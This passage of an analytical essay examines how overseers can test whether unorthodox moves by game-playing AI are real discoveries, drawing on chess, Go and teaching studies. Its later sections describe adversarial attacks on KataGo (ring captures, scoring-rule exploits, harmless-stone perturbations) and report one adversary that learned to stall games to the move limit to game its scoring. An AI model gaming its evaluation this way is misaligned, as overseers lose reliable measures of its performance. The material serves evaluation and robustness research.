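Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 Elo points on average. In 93,306 games between Western and Soviet players, it raised the probability of winning by 6 percentage points. The two groups showed no systematic difference in trend before 1977 and converged again after 1989. The effect on ratings was concentrated among players who were weaker than the best machine on sale at the time, which makes a general political or economic cause less likely.

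Gaessler and Piezunka used Stockfish 10, a 2018 engine with a hand-written evaluation, as the unrelated grader for some 21 million moves. Players with access to the early machines lost 0.36 hundredths of a pawn less per move, but the standard error was 0.30, so the improvement could be chance. The result was clearer for games with White, at 0.71 hundredths of a pawn. People mostly practised as White because the machines always opened the same way when they had White. The larger improvement with White therefore fits the idea that the practice helped, although the difference between the colours isn't statistically significant either.

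Support from the independent grader was therefore much weaker than support from the results. The grading also started at White's twelfth move, so it missed the opening, where players most often borrow ideas. The chess computers of the 1970s and 1980s were mainly practice partners, and most were weaker than a master. The study shows how to avoid circularity, but it provides little evidence about the unorthodox ideas of modern engines.

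Chess players who train against a computer get less practice in punishing careless mistakes, because people make mistakes that a computer wouldn't. Gaessler and Piezunka counted a move as a blunder if it was among the worst 10% by Stockfish's evaluation. An opponent's blunder raised the probability of winning by 32.4 percentage points for players without access to chess computers and by 29.6 points for players with access.

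The researchers conclude that people who trained with computers did not learn to exploit human mistakes. This overstates the result, because these players still got more than 90% of the usual benefit from an opponent's blunder. In games where the opponent blundered, they won about 5 percentage points more often than players without computer access. Their smaller benefit may be partly because players who already win more often have less to gain from a blunder. Still, skills learned from a machine may work best against machine-like opponents, and an engine's grades of a player's moves wouldn't show this.

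### Why ratings can't show an improvement that everyone shares

Ratings might seem to be the obvious independent measure, since they come from results and not from an engine. But after each game, a player's rating changes only by

K × (actual score − expected score),

where K sets the size of the step and the expected score comes from the gap between the two ratings. If a player rated 2000 and one rated 1800 both learn enough from an engine to be 100 points stronger, the first still scores 76% against the second, and neither rating moves.

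Ratings also fail to show harm that all players share. If every professional copied the same bad opening from an engine, each would suffer from it about as often as the others, and ratings would not change. Results between humans can show whether an idea helps or hurts only if some players haven't adopted it.

This may be why Gaessler and Piezunka found a much smaller effect on ratings than on wins. A gain of 11 rating points raises a player's expected score against an equally rated opponent from 50% to only 51.6%. Western players often played each other, and in those games a shared improvement cancelled out. It could show fully only in games against Soviet players.

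In chess, unlike in Go, the draw rate can reveal an improvement shared by all players, because strong players draw more often than weak ones. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) estimates that before the pandemic, two players rated 1700 drew 27% of their games and two rated 2300 drew 40%. If everyone improves, ratings can stay the same while draws become more common.

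Ben-Moshe and Genesove examined 3.9 million slow tournament chess games from March 2015 to November 2023. The draw rate rose from about 24% before the pandemic interrupted play in early 2020 to about 28% after play resumed, while the distribution of ratings hardly changed. Stockfish 12, released during the interruption in September 2020, was the first version of that free engine to use a neural network and was about 130 Elo points stronger than its predecessor.

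More draws can leave ratings unchanged because a draw counts as half a win. Suppose White used to win 40% of games, draw 24% and lose 36%, for an average score of 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52. If White now wins 38%, draws 28% and loses 34%, the average is 0.38 + 0.14, which is still 0.52.

To put the change in rating points, Ben-Moshe and Genesove looked for the earlier rating R* whose results best match those of today's rating R. They found

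R* = 559.9 + 0.792 × R.

A player rated 2000 after the pandemic draws about as often as a player rated 2144 did before it, and a player rated 1700 draws about as often as one rated 1906 did. This suggests that weaker players gained most. The formula accounts for more than 90% of the change in each of draws, White wins and Black wins, but these aren't separate confirmations because the three percentages must add up to 100%.

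The new engine and the pandemic arrived within months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Ben-Moshe and Genesove can rule out some ways the pandemic might have increased draws. The draw rate stayed high to the end of the data and even rose slightly, whereas it should have fallen back if players were only rusty or cautious on their return. A change in who was playing can't explain most of the increase, because the same two players with the same colours also drew about four percentage points more often than before. They found no rule change that would account for it.

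But they had no information on moves, preparation or engine use. Months of online play could have changed how people prepare, or made them more willing to settle for a draw, without any help from better engines. There is also evidence that ratings had been falling below players' real strength. In 2024 the International Chess Federation raised the ratings of players below 2000 for that reason, adding 120 points at 1700. It added nothing at 2000 or above, where the draw rate had also gone up, so falling ratings probably aren't the full explanation.

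The rise in draws is therefore decent evidence that chess players in general got better, and it doesn't depend on an engine grading their moves. It is much weaker evidence that neural-network engines caused the improvement.

### From an average gain to a single move

Even if engines did make people better players, that wouldn't prove that any particular strange move was good. Shin and colleagues found an average gain of about 0.6 points per move in Go. The average would be the same if 80% of players' changes were improvements gaining 1 point and 20% were mistakes losing 1 point. An overseer who accepted a move because "play improved after AI" couldn't tell whether it was one of the improvements or one of the mistakes.

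Choi and colleagues found that players improved mainly by making fewer errors that lost 10 points or more and by making their worst mistake in a game less severe. A professional can do that by dropping bad habits, without adopting anything that earlier experts would have found odd, so much of the gain may not come from unorthodox moves.

An overseer could instead compare the results of human games played with the new move and with the old one. The players would have to be of similar strength, because champions may take up a move first and win with it anyway. If the new move raises the chance of winning by 0.6 percentage points, the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 56,000 games with each move. A difference of 5 points reaches it after about 800 games with each. Choi and colleagues' five years of major professional games come to fewer than 25,000 in total. Human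 results can therefore show that a popular move is seriously bad, but they can't distinguish a small improvement from a small mistake.

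## Experiments in teaching an AI's ideas to experts

Game records rarely isolate the effect of one idea, but an experimenter can do so by teaching players a single idea from a program and testing whether they can use it in positions they haven't seen. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four chess grandmasters in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Sadler and Regan had found AlphaZero's rook's pawn advance by studying its games, but people who study games tend to notice what they already have words for. Schut's team, which included researchers at DeepMind, could look inside the network, so they searched there for ideas without deciding in advance what to look for.

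### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns the board into a list of numbers. The list has 16,384 entries in layer 19, one of the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched. They represent a concept as a direction, v, which gives each entry a weight. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position displays the concept.

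To find such directions, the team used AlphaZero's search. From a given position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and a line that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the layer's list after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of the rejected one. If the plan is to prevent something, the inequality points the other way. Among the directions that meet the conditions, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. (In practice the chosen line has to win by some margin, because a direction made entirely of zeros would satisfy the formula as it stands.)

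Suppose the list had only three entries, and after one move it was (4, 7, 2) in the chosen line and (4, 3, 5) in the rejected line. The direction (0, 1, 0) correctly scores the chosen line higher, with 7 against 3. But (0, 0, −1) does too, with −2 against −5. If the lists after the next move are (1, 6, 4) and (1, 2, 3), the first direction still scores the chosen line higher, with 6 against 2, but the second scores it lower, with −4 against −3. The team added more such conditions by including rejected lines that branch off later.

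They took their starting positions from AlphaZero's games, selecting those where the program chose a different move from a version of itself 75 Elo points weaker. A 75-point lead means an expected score of about 61%, so the two versions were close in strength, and their different choices probably involved things AlphaZero had learned late in training.

Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them in two stages. First, they tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to another AI. The student was an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. The team trained the student to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same snapshot on random positions from AlphaZero's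 games. Students trained on a concept learned faster, and after 50 passes through a small set of examples they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second stage tested novelty. The team extracted one set of basic directions from the network's lists for grandmaster games and another from its lists for AlphaZero's games. They tried to rebuild each concept from each set separately, using the same number of directions, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's set left the smaller error at every number tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first stage. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the first stage and 17 or 18 both.

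Neither filter can separate discoveries from artifacts. The student passes by agreeing with AlphaZero, so it can learn one of AlphaZero's systematic mistakes as easily as one of its insights. The novelty filter favours ideas that are foreign to human games, and artifacts are too. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent directions and human games produced 7,857. Schut and colleagues take this gap as evidence of concepts that humans lack, but it could also arise because AlphaZero trained on its own games and may represent them in finer detail.

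### The grandmaster study

The four participants all held or had held world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an essay on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, and each of the three phases had four puzzles per concept. In phase 1 they chose a move in every puzzle. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In phase 3 they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

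Each player saw about 24 to 32 different positions. Schut and colleagues put the number of puzzles at 36 to 48 because they count the first set again when phase 2 repeats it. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, gave the results as percentages, and the 2025 version gives counts.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 → 42 |
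| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 → 58 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 → 42 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38 → 44 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | |

The preprint and the published version differ slightly for the fourth player. The preprint's 44% fits 7 out of 16, whereas 7 out of 15 is 47%. The published table still lists the smaller improvement of 6 points.

Everyone improved, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles, and one player accounted for five of those. The success rate rose by 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 40 points if each puzzle is treated as an independent trial.

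The published analysis makes the result look firmer than it is. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors from zero. But players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If each change is a whole number of puzzles and the total gain is 11, the smallest standard error consistent with those counts is about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still decent evidence that something changed between the phases. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

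### Provoking a pawn

One grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four on a concept that the team illustrates with two puzzles. In the first, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3 as White's ninth move, which brings a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero preferred 9.Bg5. Black can then chase the bishop away with the pawn move 9...h6, and it retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

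After this detour the position is the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn stands on h6 instead of h7. AlphaZero's main line shows why that matters:

| Move | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | bishop back to e3 | castles |
| 11 | knight takes knight on d4 | pawn takes knight |
| 12 | queen takes pawn | knight to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen |
| 13 | pawn takes knight | bishop takes queen |
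| 14 | bishop takes bishop | |

White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, which together are worth 2 points less, and has no immediate win. But Black's pawn move to h6 has weakened the shelter of Black's king, and Schut and colleagues judge White to be better. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

In the other puzzle, AlphaZero played 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move, and in one continuation it sacrificed the pawn on b4 five moves later, close to its own king on b1. The grandmaster missed this too, but after seeing the solution explained that the queen move guards a pawn, stops a knight from reaching e4 and prepares the advance of the b-pawn, "which is not natural."

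Schut and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common, but suggest that the concept involves using threats to improve where the pieces stand. They also compared its direction with those of named concepts, and found links with gaining space and recapturing material. The grandmaster may well have learned something real from these examples, but an overseer would struggle to check an idea that nobody can state. The grandmaster also still missed half of the new puzzles after the teaching.

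### Did the grandmasters lack the concept?

The Lichess essay doubts that the players learned many concepts at all. Strong players already know that provoking a pawn move can help. But to choose 9.Bg5 for AlphaZero's reason, they also have to see the queen sacrifice several moves later and judge that it works only with the pawn on h6. The essay suggests that people often spot the right idea but reject it because they miss one critical move in the variations. The grandmasters may therefore have fallen short in calculation rather than knowledge.

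This explains the failures in phase 1 well. It explains the improvement less well, because looking through a dozen solutions doesn't make anyone much better at calculating. But the players could have learned from the solutions where to focus their effort. A grandmaster who has just seen AlphaZero give up a queen will take queen sacrifices more seriously in the next set of puzzles, whatever concept they illustrate. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming, and reply that such experienced players look for non-obvious ideas anyway.

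A control group could have settled the question. Some grandmasters would have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles in phase 2 and then taken the same test. If they had improved just as much, the gain would have come from a general readiness to look for strange moves. The team ran almost the same comparison on the student network, using random positions, but not on people. Because so few world-class players were available, the team chose to test more concepts and gave each player a different set, so the players can't be compared with each other either.

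The puzzles also changed between phases. The team assigned them at random, so the second set wasn't easier by design, but with 12 puzzles a few easy ones can change a score a lot. Schut and colleagues also mention overthinking, which could have lowered some scores.

The test's most serious limitation for an overseer is that answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move, which makes it circular in the same way as using an engine to grade professional Go moves. An unrelated engine could have graded the answers instead, or the grandmasters could have played out the positions against strong opponents who hadn't seen the solutions.

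Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, avoided both problems with a much simpler task. They paid 1,155 people to collect points by choosing ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the 400-point links. People rarely find this strategy because they avoid losses, but a program found it after training on 1,000 networks.

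The researchers formed 30 populations with five generations each. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs. Later players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and then solved new networks. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

Of the 600 people in the populations without programs, only one discovered the strategy. In all 15 of the other populations, people learned it from the programs, and in nine it survived to the last generation. Three generations after the last direct contact with a program, players in the mixed populations still averaged about 229 points more than players in the populations without programs. Between 30% and 50% of these mixed-population players mentioned the deliberate losses when describing their approach.

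Compared with the grandmaster study, this experiment is far better evidence that people can learn a machine's strategy and benefit from it, because it has a control group and measures success in points, which are exactly what the players wanted. But its strategy can be explained in one sentence, whereas Schut's team could hardly describe theirs.

### Ideas that drift away from human ones

It is unclear how many of a program's ideas people could be taught. McGrath and colleagues reconstructed many human chess concepts, at least in part, from AlphaZero's network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a less reassuring pattern in a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search.

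They tested six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (pawn-protected knights deep in enemy territory). For each, they collected positions with and without the concept and trained a probe, a simple formula for telling the two apart from the numbers in one layer. One of their three kinds of probe adapts Schut's method. In the early layers, the best probes were right 80 to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

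The measurements support only the conclusion that simple probes can't easily read these six concepts in the deeper layers, which Lomasov and colleagues describe as thinking like aliens. A network that has already used the centre to narrow down its choice of move may not need to keep a separate record of it. The later layers would then look strange even if every idea behind the move were ordinary.

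Their other test used Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, making memorised openings useless. The team trained probes on standard chess and tested them on 240 Chess960 positions labelled by experts. The best probe's accuracy fell from 84% to 72% for knight outposts and from 77% to 73% for control of the centre. The paper reports drops of 10 to 20%, but across all its concepts and probes the drops range from about 1 to 12 percentage points and average about 8.

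The team concludes that the network memorises patterns and doesn't understand principles. But a probe can also fail on unfamiliar positions because it learned something too narrow, even if the network represents the concept well. The network's playing results are better evidence than the probes. Its rating is about 2750 in standard chess, but its play falls to nearer amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the starting position but keeps the same rules for winning. A genuine discovery should still work after that kind of change. An overseer could also use shuffled starting positions to test a taught idea, by checking whether the idea still helps players who have learned it.

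### Is teachability a sign of a genuine discovery?

The case for teachability goes back to the computer scientist Donald Michie, who distinguished three grades of machine learning in 1988, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts. A weak learner improves its own predictions from data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches it to people well enough that their performance measurably improves. This makes the last grade a testable requirement, unlike a vague demand for explanations.

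Teaching also gives an overseer evidence that a score doesn't. If people who have learned an idea beat equally strong people who haven't, the idea can't depend only on a quirk of the network. A person who understands an idea can also predict where it should fail, and that prediction can be tested. The explanation of the queen sacrifice, for example, implies that the sacrifice should fail with the pawn on h7, and it does.

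Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, turned this kind of test into a score. They gave language models positions that follow from a good move and positions that follow from a weaker one, and asked for features that separate the two groups. They then checked those features on unseen positions, including some where the player makes the good move but later loses the advantage. "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the original groups perfectly, but it can't explain the advantage if the pawn is still there after the advantage has gone. They call such explanations brittle.

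A feature's score is its lowest accuracy on the three kinds of position. The best of eight language models averaged 17% when asked directly. Press and Golubev's method, which first builds a library of features that are common in winning positions, raised the best average to 30%. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations without seeing the scores and preferred the higher-scoring one 61% of the time, with a margin of error that just reaches chance (50%). An expert's preference for an explanation is therefore a weak guide to whether it holds up in new positions. Stockfish supplied both the continuations and the evaluations, so this method can show that an explanation of Stockfish's choice is bad, but not that the choice itself is bad.

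The main argument against teachability as a criterion is that people can learn exploits just as well. Anyone can understand how to earn points by turning a Lego brick upside down, and amateur Go players have learned to beat superhuman programs with an exploit that another program found. In Brinkmann's experiment, 90% of the first learners picked a machine to copy because its score was high. If the experimenters had miscounted the points, the learners would presumably have copied whatever scored well under the wrong count. Easy exploits may even be more teachable than deep discoveries, since they often involve only one trick.

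Failure to teach an idea is weak evidence against it, because the lesson may have been poor. Lun Ai and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people simple two-player games using rules that a program had learned. The rules helped when they suited human limits on learning, but otherwise people played significantly worse than those who had learned on their own. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations written by language models weren't yet good enough to teach people a strategy. It also cites earlier work finding that an explanation does harm when following it takes more effort than solving the problem without help.

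Some sound play may have no explanation short enough to teach. In 1977 Ken Thompson presented a program that used an early endgame tablebase to play the ending of king and queen against king and rook. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) quotes Michie's account of international masters playing the side with the queen against the program. They should have won, but it defended in ways they found bizarre, such as moving its rook away from its king, and they repeatedly failed. When they asked for the strategy behind these moves, they were told only that it was "in the table."

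Michie then imagined two supervisors watching a similar system run a factory or a transport network. The system does something as odd as separating the king and rook, and they have to decide whether it has broken down. If the system relies on a table like Thompson's, they can trust the action without understanding it. If it has learned only from a score, they need another way to check the action, since not understanding it is very weak evidence about whether it is right.

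## Tests that search for a strategy's weaknesses

An overseer who doesn't understand a strategy can still try to beat it. Self-play helps with this, because each copy of the program wins more by finding the other's mistakes, but the copies share most of their mistakes and so rarely punish them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes an adversary, a separate program trained to beat one particular version of KataGo. The adversary loses to human novices, but it won more than 97% of its games against a KataGo far stronger than any human.

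### How an adversary learns to beat KataGo

Like KataGo, the adversary learns from wins and losses, but it trains against a frozen copy of KataGo that can't learn from the games. When searching for a move in self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary uses KataGo's network instead. Wang's team let it run that network on any position but gave it no access to the numbers inside.

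An adversary that starts from random moves would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn very slowly, so the team first trained it against an early, weak KataGo network that didn't search. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, they switched to a later network or allowed more search visits.

The first adversary exploited an artifact of the computer scoring rules. A Go game ends when both players pass in a row. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed too early, and the adversary passed as well. Under these rules, a few doomed adversary stones still counted as alive and kept the area around them from counting as KataGo's territory, so the adversary won. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that players usually remove such stones before counting, in which case KataGo would have won. After Wang's team stopped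 KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games, and the team then trained a new adversary.

The new adversary wins by capturing stones. It places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, fills the last empty points next to it and captures the whole ring. In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10, because the adversary had opened badly. The adversary began to close in around move 74, but until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a person with a few months' experience might find.

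KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. Its training rewarded it correctly for every win and loss, but rings are rare in normal play, and the copies of itself that it trained against apparently never learned to attack them. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the same neighbouring empty points repeatedly as its calculation goes round the ring, and so rates the ring as very safe.

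### A winner that novices can beat

The adversary also wins with an unorthodox strategy, and an overseer who saw only its record against KataGo would be impressed. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the 2022 KataGo at about 5,120 Elo points when it uses 4,096 visits, and the highest human rating at 3,877. A player who scores 97% against KataGo should be about 600 points stronger than KataGo. By the Elo formula, that player would lose to the best human about once in 40,000 games.

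A novice on Wang's team beat the adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public server, where the adversary played more than 2,300 games, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. These games were slightly unfair to it, because it still used KataGo's network to predict people's moves. But its method works only if the opponent ignores the danger to the ring, which people don't do.

An overseer can turn this into a test by playing the strategy against varied opponents and looking for a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The table shows a real cycle, where A is the adversary, B is the 2022 KataGo, and C is a version of KataGo that Tseng's team retrained to resist the attack.

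| Winner's share of games | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: adversary | | 97% | under 10% |
| B: 2022 KataGo | 3% | | 66% |
| C: retrained KataGo | over 90% | 34% | |

If a single scale of strength explained these results, the odds would multiply. A's odds against B are 97 to 3, or about 32, and B's odds against C are 66 to 34, or about 1.9. A's odds against C should then be about 63, so A should win 98% of their games, but it actually wins only a few per cent.

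The cycle shows that strength alone can't explain A's wins over B, but it doesn't show which player is doing something odd. Testing against more opponents helps identify that player. The adversary won 6% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. It beats one opponent and loses to nearly all the others, so it is an opponent-specific exploit. An exploit this extreme takes few games to detect, because a strategy that won half its games against a new opponent would lose ten in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. Smaller gaps need many more games, and strong players with different styles may also produce mild cycles even when no one is using an exploit.

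The choice of opponents matters more than their number. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, studied the adversary's games and learned to attack rings without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same server, and beat it again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and other players repeated the attack against ELF OpenGo and two other strong programs.

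The adversary's exact moves work mainly against KataGo, but the weakness behind them is common to many programs. If an overseer had tested Pelrine's strategy only against such programs, which had all learned largely through self-play, it would have looked like a great discovery. The panel of opponents needs at least one that learned in another way, such as an ordinary human player, who would save the ring. Like the naval opening in Diplomacy, the strategy works only while opponents overlook the threat.

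### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's developer started training the program on rings in December 2022 by beginning 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. Within months, the original adversary lost all 400 of its test games against the new network when KataGo used search. But Wang's team trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but built them slightly differently.

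Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. For another, they trained KataGo in nine rounds. In each round, an adversary learned to beat the latest version, and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. The table gives the share of games that newly trained adversaries won.

| Defended program | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
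|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |

The higher figures for May 2024 don't mean that the extra training did harm. KataGo's developer had added positions from the earlier attack to the training, and that attack's success rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The team then found a better attack, built around a larger ring, with about a quarter as much additional training. It also did better than the earlier attack against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits.

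Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed dead. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, which is enough search for superhuman play. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks each forbidden move.

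The third defence was a different type of network. The programs that lost to ring attacks probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on big ones. Tseng's team trained a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, to about the level of top professionals. A new adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

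The team also built a position on an 11 by 11 board in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, which hardly mattered to the game, its estimate for White fell to 2%. The error therefore comes from the ring, and changing the type of network didn't remove it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself can settle on a way of judging groups that neither side ever challenges. As their transformer got stronger, it became more vulnerable to the original adversary.

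People who know how to beat one ring attack can almost certainly beat them all. But even with many examples, the programs learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. An overseer should give a program little credit for resisting an exploit its developers have already trained it on.

The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and by then KataGo had begun to release a larger type of network that the team didn't attack. The results therefore don't show whether the KataGo of 2026 has the same weakness. Its win over Shin Jinseo in July 2026 doesn't show that the weakness is gone, because the 2022 network was also much stronger than any human and still lost to ring attacks.

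### Changing a position without changing its merit

Training an adversary takes a lot of computing. The one that beat the 2022 KataGo took about 14% as much as KataGo itself. Lan and colleagues used a method that takes less computing and needs no opponent. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that made no difference, and checked whether the program still chose a good move.

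To count as meaningless, an added stone has to leave the winning chances almost unchanged when the same player is still to move:

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ η,

where s is the original position, s′ is the position with the extra stone, and η is a small tolerance. V is the winning chance according to a stronger judge, a program that searches with 800 visits. Most such stones lie inside territory that one side already controls, so people can also see that they don't matter.

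In one Go position, Black could kill a large white group. After Lan's team added two meaningless stones elsewhere, KataGo saved four black stones instead. The team found two stones that made KataGo play a losing move at 50 visits in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero games they used. Amateur players checked examples and agreed in 90% of them that KataGo's move was obviously inferior.

The 58% is the share of games in which a deliberate search found a harmless change that made KataGo go wrong, not the share of all harmless changes that do so. Wang and colleagues also note that these positions are unrealistic, because the move history makes it look as if KataGo had just chosen to waste a turn. And 50 visits is much less search than KataGo uses in serious play.

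An overseer could still use the method on a novel move. If the program still picks its strange move after 195 of 200 harmless changes to the position, the choice probably doesn't depend on an incidental detail. If it switches to another move after half of them, its evaluation there is fragile, though the move may still be good. But a stable choice can also be wrong, as KataGo's confidence in its rings was.

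The test also depends on the judge. Lan's team found that the stronger program, which served as the judge, could make the same elementary mistake as the program being tested, so they made the judge consider the move that had been best before they added the stones. A judge that shares the program's training needs this help most in the positions where the overseer most needs an independent opinion.

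### What a failed attack proves

The overseer can also use adversaries to test a single novel move. The overseer freezes the program, starts every game just after the novelty, and trains an adversary to win from there. A second adversary is trained from the position after the usual expert move. If both adversaries win 70% of their games, the program has a general weakness that the novelty didn't cause. If the first wins 70% and the second only 40%, the novelty is probably unsound, or the program follows it up badly. The overseer could find out which by having a different strong program take over after the novelty.

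A successful attack needs checking too, because the adversary may exploit the test. Tseng's team trained an adversary that won by getting KataGo to give it two stones. During training, this adversary learned to drag out games to the 900-move limit. The training program then scored the unfinished board, which might have favoured a player who would have lost if play had continued. At one point 59% of games ended this way. The team first counted these games as losses, then penalised them more heavily than ordinary losses, and the share fell to zero.

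Game theorists measure a strategy's exploitability by how much more the best possible opponent wins against it than against perfect play. If players take each colour equally often, nobody can average more than 50% against perfect play, so an adversary that wins 97% of its games against KataGo shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. A failed attack supports a weaker conclusion. It sets no upper limit on exploitability, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

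Surviving an attack can still be evidence that a strategy is genuine, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the attack finds weaknesses that exist. In the earlier invented example, there were 20 genuine discoveries and 80 artifacts. Suppose that attacks wrongly count against one genuine discovery in 20. If they expose 80% of artifacts, 19 discoveries and 16 artifacts survive, so the probability that a survivor is genuine is 19/35, or about 54%. If they expose only 30%, 56 artifacts survive and the probability is 19/75, or about 25%, which is only slightly above the 20% the overseer started with.

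The nine rounds of attack and defence give a rough idea of how often an attack misses a weakness that exists. In three of them, the new adversary did poorly against the version of KataGo it had trained to beat. The final adversary later beat all nine versions, so the weakness had been there each time. Tseng and colleagues think the three adversaries had got stuck improving a mediocre attack, and two of them had fairly short training runs. Two further adversaries, trained separately against the last version, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The final adversary still won 42% at 65,536 visits, so an overseer who had seen only the other two adversaries' results might have wrongly concluded that more search made KataGo safe.

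Stopping the search for weaknesses early can also mislead. The original adversary made little progress for the equivalent of a few hundred days on one graphics processor, then suddenly found an attack that worked against KataGo even when it used search. Starting with a better Go player doesn't solve this either. When the team began from KataGo's own network, the adversary's win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps.

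An overseer should try several attacks with different starting points, after checking that they can find a known weakness. If an attack can't beat the 2022 KataGo, for example, its failure to beat a new program is very little evidence that the new program has no weaknesses.

### Why more search by the same program is not independent

The easiest response to a doubtful move is to let the program search longer, which helps to some extent. Wang's team gave KataGo 500,000 visits in ten positions where it had made a losing move after 1,600, and it found a winning move in eight of them. Its losses to the adversary also fell, from 97% of games at 4,096 visits to 72% at 10 million, but a search that long takes more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware.

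But the team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits per move. With a billion visits on each, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. The networks that misjudge the ring also guide the search, so the search may barely explore the move that would save the ring.

An adversary can also learn to set traps that lie beyond the reach of its opponent's search. KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture when it played with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before when it played with 10 million.

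Longer search is therefore useful mainly when it changes the program's mind. If the program keeps its opinion, the overseer has learned much less.

### Do rare positions matter?

One objection is that these results reveal little about ordinary moves. Rings almost never arise unless someone builds them on purpose, and KataGo plays very well without them. A weakness that takes an adversary a hundred moves to set up is poor evidence against a corner pattern that KataGo has played in many training games.

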